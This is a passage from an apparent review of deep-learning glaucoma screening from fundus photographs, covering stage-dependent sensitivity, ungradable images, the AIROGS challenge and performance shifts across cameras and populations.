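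Han, Cho and Kang (2014), in *Correlation between Optic Nerve Parameters Obtained Using 3D Nonmydriatic Retinal Camera*, tested how well 12 residents at a Korean hospital could use the scale. The residents graded 190 eyes from stage 0 to stage 7. Of these eyes, 80 had glaucoma and 70 were suspect. A resident's grade counted as agreement only if it exactly matched the reference grade, given by a glaucoma specialist. Agreement was good from stage 0 to stage 4 and poorest at stages 5 and 6.

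Confusing stage 5 with stage 6 rarely affects a referral, because both discs are badly damaged, so this result only seems to contradict the idea that early disease is the hardest to judge. Small errors matter more in the lower stages. The specialist's average grade was 1.5 for normal eyes, 2.4 for suspects and 4.9 for eyes with glaucoma, so the average suspect was less than one stage above the average normal eye.

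The residents then had two hours of training, half of it practical, and graded the patients again without knowing their earlier scores. Weighted kappa with the specialist rose for all 12 residents, and the junior residents improved the most. Han and colleagues found that several residents had not measured the disc before the training, an error that is easy to correct. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The result is still more encouraging than that of the lecture in Malmö, after which doctors became less consistent in their diagnoses. A scale with explicit measurements may be easier to teach than a general judgement of whether a disc looks glaucomatous.

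### Software on early and advanced disease

*Performance of Deep Learning Architectures and Transfer Learning* (Christopher, Belghith and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest figures, based on 14,822 disc images from three American centres. Two graders looked for glaucomatous damage in stereoscopic photographs, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then split the damaged eyes into two groups at a mean deviation of −6 dB and measured the best network's sensitivity at several levels of specificity.

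| Specificity | Sensitivity, all glaucoma | Sensitivity, early | Sensitivity, moderate or advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 83% | 96% |
| 85% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 69% | 93% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 88% |

As specificity rises to 95%, the gap in sensitivity between early and later disease widens from 13 percentage points to 33. At that level, the network missed 45% of early cases and 12% of later ones. Screening programmes need high specificity because nearly everyone they test is healthy, so they use the settings at which the network misses the most early cases. The difference looks much smaller in the AUCs, which were 0.89 for early disease and 0.97 for later disease.

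Other studies found similar AUCs. In *Effects of Study Population, Labeling and Training on Glaucoma Detection*, Christopher, Nakahara and colleagues compared networks that teams in San Diego and Tokyo had built independently, and reported AUCs of 0.91 for mild disease and 0.98 for moderate-to-severe disease. In *Detecting glaucoma from multi-modal data using probabilistic deep learning*, the corresponding AUCs for fundus photographs were 0.92 and 0.99.

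The Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study is an exception. It took yearly photographs of people who started with raised eye pressure but normal discs and visual fields. In *Detecting Glaucoma from Fundus Photographs Using Deep Learning without Convolutions*, Fan, Alipour and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on these photographs. The AUCs were 0.86 and 0.87 for early glaucoma, but only 0.83 and 0.82 for eyes with a mean deviation worse than −6 dB. The estimates for the worse eyes are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from about 0.64 to 0.95. The test set contained only 71 eyes with glaucoma, and few of them can have reached a late stage, since the trial examined its participants regularly. Cataract also worsens mean deviation, so some of the "severe" eyes may have had little extra damage to the disc.

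Bouris, Leyva and colleagues (2026), in *A vision transformer model for the detection of glaucoma*, report almost perfect detection of early disease. They trained a network only on healthy eyes and eyes with a mean deviation better than −6 dB. On the test photographs, it found all 141 glaucoma cases and wrongly flagged one of 63 healthy eyes. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower figures, with a sensitivity of 99.4%.) The network missed only one of 956 eyes with moderate or advanced glaucoma.

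The choice of photographs may explain much of this success. All the glaucoma photographs came from the researchers' own clinic in Los Angeles, but about 92% of the healthy ones came from two Spanish collections that used different cameras. A network that had learned only to tell the Los Angeles photographs from the Spanish ones would find every case of glaucoma and correctly classify about 92% of healthy eyes. Bouris and colleagues acknowledge that the cameras may have introduced bias. Specialists also labelled the eyes by the appearance of the disc, which excluded early glaucoma they could not see. The result needs repeating with healthy and diseased eyes photographed with the same camera.

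### Classifying severity from a photograph

Software can also estimate the stage directly. Thanapaisal, Uttakit and colleagues (2025) collected 2,940 photographs from two Thai hospitals for *Machine learning technology in the classification of glaucoma severity using fundus photographs*. Glaucoma specialists staged each eye from its visual field, using the Hodapp-Parrish-Anderson criteria. The researchers had too few photographs to train a network on four classes, so they merged mild and moderate disease. The test set contained 62 eyes in each of the three resulting classes.

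The network correctly classified 90.3% of normal eyes, 82.3% of mild-to-moderate cases and 88.7% of severe ones. When the researchers trained it ten more times on different splits of the data, average sensitivity on the same test set was 83.2% for both glaucoma classes, so the higher sensitivity for severe disease was not stable.

These percentages understate how well the network would work as a screening test. When it misclassified severe eyes, it usually classified them as mild-to-moderate, which would still lead to a referral. Thanapaisal and colleagues report that it classified eight mild-to-moderate eyes and one severe eye as normal. By that count, it detected some degree of glaucoma in 87% of mild-to-moderate eyes and 98% of severe eyes, which fits the usual pattern of better detection in severe disease. However, their published rates imply only five such misses in total, so the exact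 figures are doubtful. The study excluded glaucoma suspects, poor photographs and eyes with more than moderate short- or long-sightedness, all of which a screening programme would encounter.

The network's errors occurred in eyes where the appearance of the optic disc did not match the visual field. The eight mild-to-moderate eyes it missed had small cups but measurable field loss. Ten severe eyes that it placed in the middle class had cup-to-disc ratios of only 0.7 to 0.8 but had lost sensitivity within five degrees of the centre of the field. It also wrongly classed three normal eyes with naturally large cups as glaucomatous. A network that judged the disc perfectly could still make many of these mistakes.

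### How the mix of cases changes the headline figure

Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities at each stage, weighted by the share of cases at that stage. Suppose an algorithm detects 60% of early, 85% of moderate and 95% of advanced glaucoma. The table applies these rates to 100 cases from a specialist clinic and 100 from a screening programme, where more cases are early.

| Stage | Sensitivity | Clinic: cases | Clinic: found | Screening: cases | Screening: found |
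|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 30 | 18 | 70 | 42 |
| Moderate | 85% | 30 | 25.5 | 20 | 17 |
| Advanced | 95% | 40 | 38 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 81.5 | 100 | 68.5 |

The algorithm's sensitivity is 81.5% in the clinic and 68.5% in screening, although it analyses every eye the same way. A screening programme that chose it for its sensitivity in the clinic would find 13 fewer of every 100 cases than expected, even with the same camera and image quality.

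The 2018 results from Christopher and colleagues show how overall sensitivity depends on the mix of disease stages. Their network's overall sensitivity was 62% at 95% specificity, which implies that about four-fifths of the glaucoma images showed early disease. If only one-fifth had, the same network's sensitivity would have been about 81%. A screening programme can recalculate overall sensitivity for its own patients only if a study reports sensitivity by stage.

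### Does repeat screening make up for early misses?

Defenders of screening can reply that early misses do little harm. *Multi-Dataset Comparison of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hwang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that glaucoma typically progresses slowly. A later screening round may therefore find the disease before the patient loses useful sight. The screening example partly supports this reply, because 28 of the 31.5 cases the algorithm misses in every hundred are early and only 3.5 are moderate or advanced.

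The share of early cases that repeated screening finds depends on attendance. If each round independently finds 60% of early cases and everyone attends, three rounds will find 94%. If each person has a 70% chance of attending any given round, the figure falls to 80%. If the same 30% of people never attend, it falls to about 66%, and further rounds cannot raise it above 70%. In the Los Angeles programme, 35% of people referred for possible glaucoma did not attend their examination, and people who have received a clear result may feel even less need to return.

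The harm from a missed case also depends on how fast the disease progresses. Suppose a programme screens every three years and misses an eye at −3 dB. If the eye loses 0.5 dB a year, it will be at −4.5 dB in the next round and will take six years to leave the early band. If it loses 2 dB a year, it will already be at −9 dB. The algorithm is then more likely to detect the disease, but the patient cannot recover the 6 dB lost in the meantime. After another miss or a skipped appointment, the eye will be at −15 dB by the following round. A slow average rate of progression therefore understates the harm to the patients who progress fastest, who have the most to gain from early treatment.

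The 94% figure is also too high if the algorithm keeps missing the same eyes, as may happen in Lisbon. Comparing each new photograph with the old one could help. *Predicting retinal nerve fiber layer thickness* (2025) tested a network that estimates the thickness of the nerve fibre layer from photographs of people with raised eye pressure. For each extra micrometre of estimated thinning per year, people developed glaucoma at about six times the rate (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 10.6). A programme that keeps earlier photographs and measures change could therefore gain more from repeat screening than one that reads each photograph on its own.

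Some flags that look like errors may be early detections. In *Detecting Glaucoma in the Ocular Hypertension Study Using Deep Learning* (2022), a network flagged some photographs taken before the trial's committee had diagnosed any glaucoma. At 90% specificity, it flagged 27.5% of those who later developed the disease (56 of 204) and 11.4% of those who did not (50 of 440). If 11.4% is the background rate of false alarms, the 56 flags include about 33 more than false alarms alone would produce.

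Thakur, Goldbaum and Yousefi (2020), in *Predicting Glaucoma before Onset Using Deep Learning*, trained separate networks on photographs from different periods of the same trial. The AUC was 0.95 after onset, 0.88 one to three years before onset and 0.77 four to seven years before. They excluded about a quarter of the trial's photographs for severe flaws, which probably raised the AUCs. The networks may have detected damage too slight for the trial's readers to see, or healthy anatomy that carries a higher risk, such as a large cup. Either would help in deciding whom to screen again soon, but would not justify telling a patient that they have glaucoma.

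### Why a second look may add little

Early glaucoma is hard to recognise because healthy discs vary so much. An eye whose vertical cup-to-disc ratio has grown from 0.3 to 0.5 has lost a good deal of rim, but many healthy eyes also have a ratio of 0.5, and a single photograph does not show the change. In signal detection terms, the bell curves for healthy and early glaucomatous discs overlap heavily. Calculated from the sensitivities at 95% specificity in the 2018 study by Christopher and colleagues, the distance between the healthy and glaucomatous curves was about 1.8 standard deviations for early disease and 2.8 for moderate or advanced disease.

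The Egyptian graders' frequent disagreements over suspicious discs suggest that people struggle with the same eyes. Some of these eyes may show no recognisable sign of glaucoma in a photograph. In the data that Thakur and colleagues used, 22% of the glaucoma photographs came from eyes that had an abnormal visual field but in which the trial's readers had found no glaucomatous disc damage. The network's AUC was 0.88 for these eyes and 0.97 for eyes with disc damage. The network detected something in many of the eyes without disc damage, but a person checking the ones it missed would be looking at discs that trained readers had already judged free of glaucomatous damage.

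A programme gains less from sending doubtful photographs to a person when early disease leaves no visible sign. Suppose the algorithm misses 40 of 100 early cases, and a second reader also detects 60% of early disease. If their errors were independent, the reader would find 24 of the 40. But if 30 of those 40 discs look normal to everyone, the reader can find at most ten. A second reading helps most when the first reader has overlooked a visible sign, such as a notch or a haemorrhage. This may have happened in Lisbon, where the experts and the software each found cases that the other had missed.

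A different test can add information that the photograph lacks. In *Detecting glaucoma from multi-modal data using probabilistic deep learning*, adding the visual field test to the photograph raised the AUC for early disease from 0.92 to 0.98. The field test alone reached 0.97, so most of the gain came from that test. These figures overstate its accuracy if the reference diagnoses relied on it, and it takes far longer than a photograph. However, when the disc looks normal, a field test is more likely to detect early disease than another opinion on the same photograph.

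## Poor and ungradable photographs

Blur, bad lighting and bad framing hide signs of damage, such as a notch or a haemorrhage, that would be plain in a better picture of the same eye. Poor photographs are common in screening, and they come more often from older people, who are also more likely to have glaucoma.

### How a photograph hides the disc

Blur destroys the finest detail first. The stripes of the nerve fibre layer are faint even in a sharp photograph, so wedge-shaped defects in it are among the first signs to disappear. The small vessels on the disc disappear next, along with the bends in them that mark the cup's real edge. The grader then has to judge the edge by colour, which is unreliable. The disc can remain visible as a pale circle, so a photograph may look usable even when nobody can measure the cup in it.

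Lighting changes the apparent size of the cup. *The effect of photographic light brightness on cup to disc ratio grading* (McSoley, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of 50 children under anaesthesia, with each child photographed at three light settings. Nine glaucoma specialists estimated the cup-to-disc ratio in all 150 photographs, in random order. Their average estimate was 0.47 at the dark setting, 0.48 at the medium one and 0.53 at the bright one. They also agreed least on the bright photographs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.74 on the dark ones. Every photograph showed the small vessels clearly, so an ordinary quality check would probably have passed them all.

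A shift of 0.05 matters near a cut-off. Suppose 5% of healthy eyes have a ratio of 0.7 or more, and healthy ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Adding 0.05 to every estimate would raise that share to about 9.5%. McSoley and colleagues report that, with a cut-off of 0.7, 18% of the children would have been classed as glaucoma suspects from dark photographs and 26% from bright ones. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the averages, and all the children had some eye disease, so the size of the effect in adult screening is uncertain.

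Small pupils also darken photographs, but drops that widen the pupils greatly reduce the problem. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, which covers diabetic eye photography, found that on average 17.8% of images were ungradable without drops and 6.1% with them. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* compared the two conditions in the same 700 people. Neither grader could read either eye in 12.0% of people without drops, compared with 1.1% with drops.

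A cataract scatters light inside the eye and lowers the contrast of the whole picture, and drops do not clear it. In the study of 700 people, specialists could not assess 40 eyes even in the examination that served as the reference, and 37 of those eyes had an advanced cataract or similar clouding of the lens.

Framing is a particular problem when a programme reuses photographs from diabetic screening, which usually centre on the macula, the part of the retina used for sharp central vision. In *The Appropriateness of Digital Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Images*, Almazroa, Woodward and colleagues (2020) took one photograph of each eye, without drops, from 123 women in Michigan. Of 245 photographs, 29 missed the disc because the woman had moved and 50 showed it too poorly for the software to process, which left 166 (68%). However, the body of the paper attributes all 79 failures to a missing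 disc.

Even those 166 photographs were poorly suited to measuring the cup-to-disc ratio. The software's estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.41 with a clinician's estimates at the examination, and those of three glaucoma specialists reading the photographs had correlations between 0.51 and 0.69. The software's ratio could be about 0.4 higher or lower than the clinician's.

### General quality and disc quality

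A photograph can be good overall but useless for glaucoma screening, or poor overall but still usable for it. Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) point out in *EFIQA* that fundus photography has no fixed standard of quality. Glaucoma screening needs a correctly exposed disc but can tolerate a dark macula, whereas screening for macular degeneration needs a clear macula. A network that has learned one standard will make systematic mistakes when a different one applies.

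A single total score doesn't show whether the disc and cup are visible. *FundaQ-8* (Lee, Asnir and colleagues, 2025) gives a photograph up to two points for each of eight features, including sharpness, colour, the macula, the disc and the cup, and divides the total by 16. One example photograph received full marks for the disc and the cup but nothing for the other six features, so it scored 0.25, well inside the paper's "bad" range. A photograph with no visible disc or cup could still score 0.75. For glaucoma, the separate marks for the disc and cup are more useful than the total.

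The same conflict probably affects a large German study. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, ran four free quality programs on 203,493 photographs of 48,460 people, taken without pupil-dilating drops. The programs passed between 74% and 87% of the photographs, and all four passed the same 68%, so they disagreed on at least 19%. The camera operators had taken one photograph centred on the macula and one centred on the disc. In right eyes, two programs found a gradable photograph about as often in either position. The other two found one less often when the disc was in the centre, in 80% of participants instead of 85% for one program and 72% instead of 88% for the other. Both were trained on EyeQ, a set of diabetic-screening photographs with quality labels meant for general eye screening. They may have marked photographs down because the macula was off-centre,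 which matters little for glaucoma.

One of these two programs, AutoMorph, ranked 100 of the German photographs much as five experts did, with a correlation of 0.88. But it failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on 194 photographs from another collection, which had the outer retina cropped away. Its scores there imply that it passed every photograph, including the 69 bad ones.

Wang and colleagues' own method trains mostly without quality labels. One network first learns what a complete pattern of retinal vessels looks like. It then fills the gaps in incomplete vessel maps, and the filled areas show where vessels were hidden in the photograph. A second network learns to predict these areas directly from the photograph, producing a map of poor regions instead of a single score. Across three outside collections, the method's average accuracy, weighting good and bad photographs equally, was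 90.8%, compared with 88.8% for the best alternative. It still needed some labelled photographs from each collection to turn the map into a decision. A clinic could give the disc more weight in such a map, but missing vessels are only an indirect sign that the cup edge is hidden. The researchers did not test the method on glaucoma.

Other networks are trained only on photographs of the optic disc. Bouris, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Network for Automated Image Quality Assessment of Optic Disc Photographs*, used 2,377 photographs that glaucoma specialists had rated good, acceptable or poor. They warn that a general quality network can mistake disc haemorrhages, or atrophy around the disc, for poor image quality. On 292 new photographs, their network matched the specialists' majority rating 85% of the time, or 97% when it only had to separate usable from unusable. Only 14 of the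 292 were poor, so a program that passed every photograph would have scored 95% on the simpler task. The kappa of 0.65 is a better guide to performance because it corrects for chance agreement.

Borderline photographs are the hardest to classify by quality. In *A Deep Learning System for Automated Quality Evaluation of Optic Disc Photographs*, a network recognised 94% of good photographs and 82% of poor ones from outside hospitals, but only 65% of borderline ones. Human graders also disagree about which photographs are acceptable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader rejected 105 photographs, of which a second accepted 46 and a third accepted 34.

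### Glaucoma accuracy at two levels of quality

Chuter, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Identifies High-Quality Fundus Photographs and Increases Accuracy*, measured how much poor image quality reduces the accuracy of glaucoma detection. They trained a network to judge image quality, using photographs that two experts had sorted by whether they could tell if the eye had glaucoma. They then used it to divide 12,278 photographs from the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study into good and poor, and ran an existing glaucoma network on both groups. The AUC was 0.87 for good photographs and 0.77 for poor ones.

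| Specificity | Sensitivity, 11,729 good photographs | Sensitivity, 549 poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 53% |
| 85% | 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 95% | 56% | 23% |

At the strictest setting, the network missed 44% of glaucoma in good photographs and 77% in poor ones. The researchers fixed specificity separately in each group, so the table does not show how the network would perform with one threshold for all photographs, as a clinic would use. With a single threshold, poor photographs might produce more false alarms as well as more misses. The group with poor photographs was also small, and its eyes may have differed from the others in more than picture quality. A better-controlled experiment would photograph the same eyes well and badly, as McSoley and colleagues did with brightness.

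Removing poor photographs makes little difference to the overall result unless there are many of them. If glaucoma were equally common in poor photographs and the rest, including the 4.5% of photographs that were poor in this study would lower sensitivity at 95% specificity from 56% to about 54.5%. If a quarter of the photographs were poor, sensitivity would fall to about 48%.

The filter also makes mistakes. In a separate test on 11,350 photographs, it rejected 398, but the experts had found only 62 of these ungradable. When Chuter and colleagues looked at the other 336, they found real faults such as blur, but also glaucoma obvious enough for the experts to recognise anyway. An automatic filter can therefore discard some of the most urgent cases. A programme could reduce this risk by running the glaucoma software on rejected photographs too, and acting on any clear sign of disease.

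### The AIROGS challenge

*AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a challenge that was the main benchmark of its time for ungradable photographs. The challenge used 112,732 photographs of 60,071 people from 500 diabetic-screening centres across the United States. Teams had about three months, ending in March 2022, to build software to detect referable glaucoma and recognise photographs it could not grade.

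The organisers chose their graders by examination. Ninety experienced ophthalmologists and optometrists classified the stereoscopic photographs from the European Optic Disc Assessment Trial, and 30 passed with an overall accuracy of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 92%. This standard was above the average for ophthalmologists in the original trial. If a grader's sensitivity fell below 80% or specificity below 95% during the work, the organisers removed that grader and had others regrade the photographs. Twenty graders remained at the end.

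Camera operators had taken three photographs of each eye. A grader saw the first and chose "referable glaucoma", "no referable glaucoma" or "ungradable". The grader saw the next photograph only after choosing "ungradable". Referable glaucoma meant signs that the grader expected to accompany visual field loss, so the definition left out much early disease. Two graders worked independently on each eye. If they disagreed, the decision went to a glaucoma specialist who had scored at least 95% in the examination.

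The training set contained 101,442 photographs, all gradable. The test set contained 11,290, of which 1,602 showed referable glaucoma, 8,134 did not, and 1,554 were ungradable. The organisers withheld ungradable photographs from training because no collection could cover every defect that makes a photograph ungradable, and they wanted software that could detect unfamiliar defects as well as common ones. Teams could not use fundus photographs from other sources. They submitted working programs instead of answers, so they could not inspect the test photographs.

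### Five ways to detect an ungradable photograph

One approach was to look for the optic disc. The team RWTH-CuP marked the disc in 3,221 photographs and trained a detector that reports how confident it is of having found one. A second network judged whether the photograph was too poor to grade, having learned from 600 borderline photographs and 2,000 good ones that the team had picked from the training set. The final score was

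ungradability = (1 − confidence in the disc) + score from the second network

Because the two parts are added, a high value in either is enough to flag the photograph. Suppose the detector finds a badly blurred disc with confidence 0.95. The first part is only 0.05, but if the second network gives the photograph 0.9, the total is 0.95. Another team, which finished ninth overall, multiplied disc confidence by other measures, so a low value in one could cancel a high value in another.

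Some teams used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on gradable photographs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that a photograph is ungradable. Other teams made their own bad photographs. UPF+AIML, for example, altered the brightness, colour and sharpness of photographs until they were unusable, then trained a network to distinguish them from the originals. This method works best for the kinds of faults that were simulated in training.

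Several teams rejected photographs when the glaucoma network's output was uncertain, meaning that its score was near the middle or that several networks gave different scores. But a sharp photograph of a borderline disc also produces uncertainty, and a photograph that shows no disc at all can get a confident score.

The last group measured how unfamiliar a photograph was to the network. Kondo, Kasai and Hirasawa (2022), in *Computer Aided Diagnosis and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Glaucoma Screening*, used a quantity called energy. Before a network gives its final score, it produces one raw number for each possible answer, here *a* for glaucoma and *b* for no glaucoma:

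energy = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Large raw numbers give low energy, which is taken as a sign of a familiar photograph. If *a* is 5 and *b* is −1, the energy is about −5.0. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, the energy is higher, about −1.1, and the photograph is more likely to fail the check. In a preliminary test on a tenth of the test set, kappa between the check and the human labels was only 0.36.

The top three teams overall, and the top three on both measures of ungradability, all used a network's confidence in locating the optic disc to identify ungradable photographs. This suits the task because a grader who cannot find the disc, whether because of darkness, blur or framing, cannot judge it. The method also ignores faults elsewhere in the retina, whereas general measures of unfamiliarity may react to a rare camera or another disease, neither of which need prevent a judgement about glaucoma.

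However, the leading teams also differed in other ways, so the ranking is not a controlled comparison. Most of them looked at poor photographs themselves before setting their cut-offs. A good cut-off can make up for a mediocre score. One team came eleventh for ranking photographs by gradability but fourth for the final yes-or-no decisions.

### AIROGS results and two cautions

The table compares the best algorithms with the graders. A different team achieved each of the three algorithm results.

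| Task | Best algorithm | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Referable glaucoma | 85% sensitivity at 95% specificity | 86% sensitivity at 94% specificity |
| Ungradable photographs, agreement with the labels | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.85 |
| Ungradable photographs, sensitivity at 97% specificity | 90% | 95% |

On gradable photographs, the best algorithm matched the graders at detecting glaucoma, and seven of the 14 teams exceeded the standard of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity that the graders had to maintain. The graders were better at identifying ungradable photographs. At 90% sensitivity, the software missed about 155 of the 1,554 ungradable photographs, twice as many as a grader would at 95%. The same programs also performed well on three smaller datasets from elsewhere.

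The graders had an advantage in this comparison because they had helped to make the labels against which the organisers scored them. If both graders missed the same case of glaucoma, the label became "no referable glaucoma" and the miss did not count against either of them. Suppose each grader misses 20 of 100 cases, and both miss the same 15. If the specialist correctly decides the 10 cases on which they disagree, 85 cases receive the label "referable glaucoma". Each grader has found 80 of those 85, so each has a measured sensitivity of 94%, although the true figure is 80%. The software's output was not used to set the test labels, so it could benefit in this way only by repeating the graders' shared errors. de Vente and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the software could reproduce careful graders' decisions, but weaker evidence of how much glaucoma the software or the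 graders would find.

The share of ungradable photographs in the AIROGS dataset is also a poor estimate of how often a single photograph is ungradable. It was 1.4% in the full dataset, but the organisers had removed every ungradable photograph from the training part. They had also kept a gradable photograph of an eye if any of the three attempts produced one. If a quarter of single photographs failed, and the attempts were independent, all three would fail in only 1.6% of eyes. The share in the test set was 13.8%, but the organisers had deliberately included extra ungradable photographs there.

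### How often photographs fail in screening

The share of participants with usable photographs varies widely in actual programmes. In Barcelona, Anton and colleagues obtained useful photographs from 92.1% of participants. The figure for OCT was only slightly higher, at 94%, so replacing the camera with a scanner would not have removed the problem. In the Australian general practices that Jan and colleagues studied, the software could not analyse photographs from a third of participants.

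Much of the variation comes from whether a study counts photographs, people with at least one ungradable eye, or people with two. If 15% of single photographs are ungradable, and each eye's result is independent, about 28% of people will have an ungradable photograph of at least one eye, but only 2% will have ungradable photographs of both. Retakes and eye drops lower the rate. The order of the photographs also matters, because the flash makes the pupils shrink. In the German cohort, all four programs passed the photograph of the right macula in 81% of participants, but passed the last photograph, of the left disc, in 59%. Some of that drop is probably because the programs are more likely to pass photographs with the macula in the center.

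A low rejection rate can also mean that the software grades photographs it should reject, so rejection rate alone is a poor way to compare products. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study from India, the software accepted 99.5% of eyes, while human graders accepted about 93%. The graders rejected 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The software gave a result for 46 of the 50, including all those with cataracts.

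### The people left out

Patients with ungradable photographs tend to be older. Roa and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of photographs were gradable in people under 40, but only 40.8% in the oldest group. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Detection Rate of Glaucoma Screening with Optic Disk Photos* reports that in Barcelona, people over 74 made up a fifth of participants but over a third of those with poor images. In that programme, glaucoma was also suspected more often in people who were older or had poor visual acuity. Cataract, small pupils and glaucoma all become more common with age, so glaucoma is probably more common in patients with ungradable photographs than in the rest.

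Leaving people with ungradable photographs out of the denominator makes a system look better. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of diabetic screening in Liberia, reports that 26.7% of all 3,164 photographs were ungradable. The share fell to 5.8% after the researchers excluded people with certain eye conditions and counted only those with at least one gradable eye. Both figures are correct, but a clinic needs the first to plan for everyone who walks in.

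The effect of excluding people with poor photographs on reported accuracy depends on how many are excluded. *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* excluded six of 219 patients because of poor images and reported a sensitivity of 91% for confirmed or suspected glaucoma. Counting all six as missed cases would lower sensitivity only to about 88%. The participants were a specialist's patients, and about half had dilated pupils when photographed.

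A screening programme may have many more unreadable photographs. Suppose it photographs 10,000 people and the photographs of 1,500 are unreadable. Suppose also that glaucoma affects 3% of the people with readable photographs and 8% of the others, who are older, and that the software has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% on readable photographs.

| What happens to the 1,500 | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
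|---|---|---|---|
| The study excludes them | 85% | 95% | 629 |
| The clinic sends them home | 58% | 96% | 629 |
| The clinic refers them all | 90% | 81% | 2,129 |

The first row shows the accuracy that would be published, but no clinic can choose that option. Sending the 1,500 home leaves 120 people with glaucoma unexamined, in addition to the 38 the software misses. If glaucoma were equally common in both groups, sensitivity would be 72% instead of 58%, so the difference in age accounts for much of the lost sensitivity. Referring all 1,500 finds those 120 people but more than triples the number of referrals.

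Some people with ungradable photographs get gradable ones at the next screening round. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable, and 28% had ungradable photographs again at their next screening. A second attempt on the same day, with drops, would probably produce gradable photographs for more people and allow their glaucoma to be found sooner. Those who still have no gradable photograph, many of whom have cataracts, need an eye examination whether or not they have glaucoma.

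## Tests on new cameras, clinics and populations

A network's accuracy often drops when the cameras, patients or labels differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this change distribution shift, and call photographs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution. *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection* (2026), for example, treats two public glaucoma collections, CRFO and ACRIMA, as out-of-distribution because of how clinics took and cropped the pictures. A quality check does not catch out-of-distribution photographs that are sharp, well lit and centred on the disc.

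A test on outside data usually changes several things at once: the camera and its field of view, the anatomy of the patients' eyes, how common and how advanced the disease is, and the rule people used to label the photographs. Each affects the results differently, and a drop in accuracy does not show which one caused it.

### Cameras and framing

Photographs from different cameras differ in colour, lighting and angle of view. The optic disc takes up about 23% of the picture's height in a typical 30-degree photograph, but only about 15% in a 45-degree one. A network that has learned to recognise a thin rim at one scale may not recognise it at another.

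Researchers in Leuven measured the effect of field of view alone in *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*. They had trained a network called G-RISK on 23,930 photographs from one glaucoma clinic, all taken with one model of camera set to 30 degrees. They then cropped a random tenth of the AIROGS photographs in several ways, which left the patients, the disease and the labels unchanged. The AUC was 0.972 with a 30-degree crop centred on the disc, 0.921 with the original 45-degree photographs and 0.764 with an 18-degree crop. The 18-degree crop normally still contains the whole disc, so a grader could read it, but G-RISK had never processed discs that filled so much of the picture.

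Changing the camera alone can have a small effect. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on Canon photographs and tested them on Nikon photographs from the same Brazilian dataset, which used one labelling protocol. The AUC for detecting an enlarged cup-to-disc ratio fell from 0.871 to 0.850. For retinal haemorrhages it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, although that estimate is very uncertain, and for diabetic retinopathy it did not fall. A large cup is a coarse feature, which may be why a change of camera affects its detection less than that of a small bleed.

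Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera, since specialists rated 18.6% of the Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, mostly for poor framing. Tang also measured ranking rather than referrals, so a general rise in scores could cause more false alarms without changing these AUCs.

A drop in performance that seems to come from a new camera can also come from harder cases. G-RISK's AUC was 0.986 on the test photographs of the first REFUGE challenge and 0.867 on those of the second, which came from a different make of camera. But the AUC for cup-to-disc ratios from experts' outlines also fell, from 0.946 to 0.757. The second set probably contained more eyes whose cup size did not match their diagnosis, so the new camera is unlikely to explain all of the drop in G-RISK's AUC.

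### Ancestry, disc size and tilt

Disc size and retinal colour vary between ancestry groups. Large healthy discs have large cups, so a threshold that suits one population can produce many false alarms in another. A network can also learn the errors that ophthalmologists make when labelling unusually large and small discs.

People of African ancestry develop the most common form of glaucoma more often and more severely than other people, but most training sets include few of them. Li, Salowe and colleagues, in *Development of deep learning model to screen for primary open-angle glaucoma*, trained a network on 64,129 photographs of 2,464 people of African ancestry at the University of Pennsylvania. Each visit produced a series of photographs, some spoiled by blinks or other faults. The AUC was 0.82 for single photographs without selection. It rose to 0.90 when another network picked the most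 informative photographs, which matched the result for photographs chosen by trained graders. Averaging the scores of the six best photographs from a visit raised it to 0.925.

The researchers also tested the network on REFUGE's photographs of Chinese patients. On single, unselected photographs, the AUC was 0.920 for these patients and 0.83 for the network's own population. The AUC of 0.925 for its own population depended on selecting and averaging six photographs. Picture quality probably explains much of the difference between the two populations, since selection alone raised the AUC for the network's own population to 0.90.

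Li and colleagues conclude that training set size is critical for transfer between ancestries. When they cut their training set to the size of REFUGE, the AUC fell to 0.579 on the Chinese photographs, but it also fell to 0.604 on patients of African ancestry. The network had therefore learned little from the smaller set that could transfer.

| Training data | AUC, African-ancestry patients | AUC, Chinese patients (REFUGE) |
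|---|---|---|
| African-ancestry patients, full set | 0.831 | 0.920 |
| African-ancestry patients, reduced set | 0.604 | 0.579 |
| Chinese patients (REFUGE) | 0.611 | 0.825 |

The last two rows use training sets of the same size. A network trained on patients of African ancestry did no better on that population than one trained on Chinese patients. Both networks performed so poorly that the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained ones. A fair test of the effect of ancestry would need two large training sets with the same camera and labelling rule.

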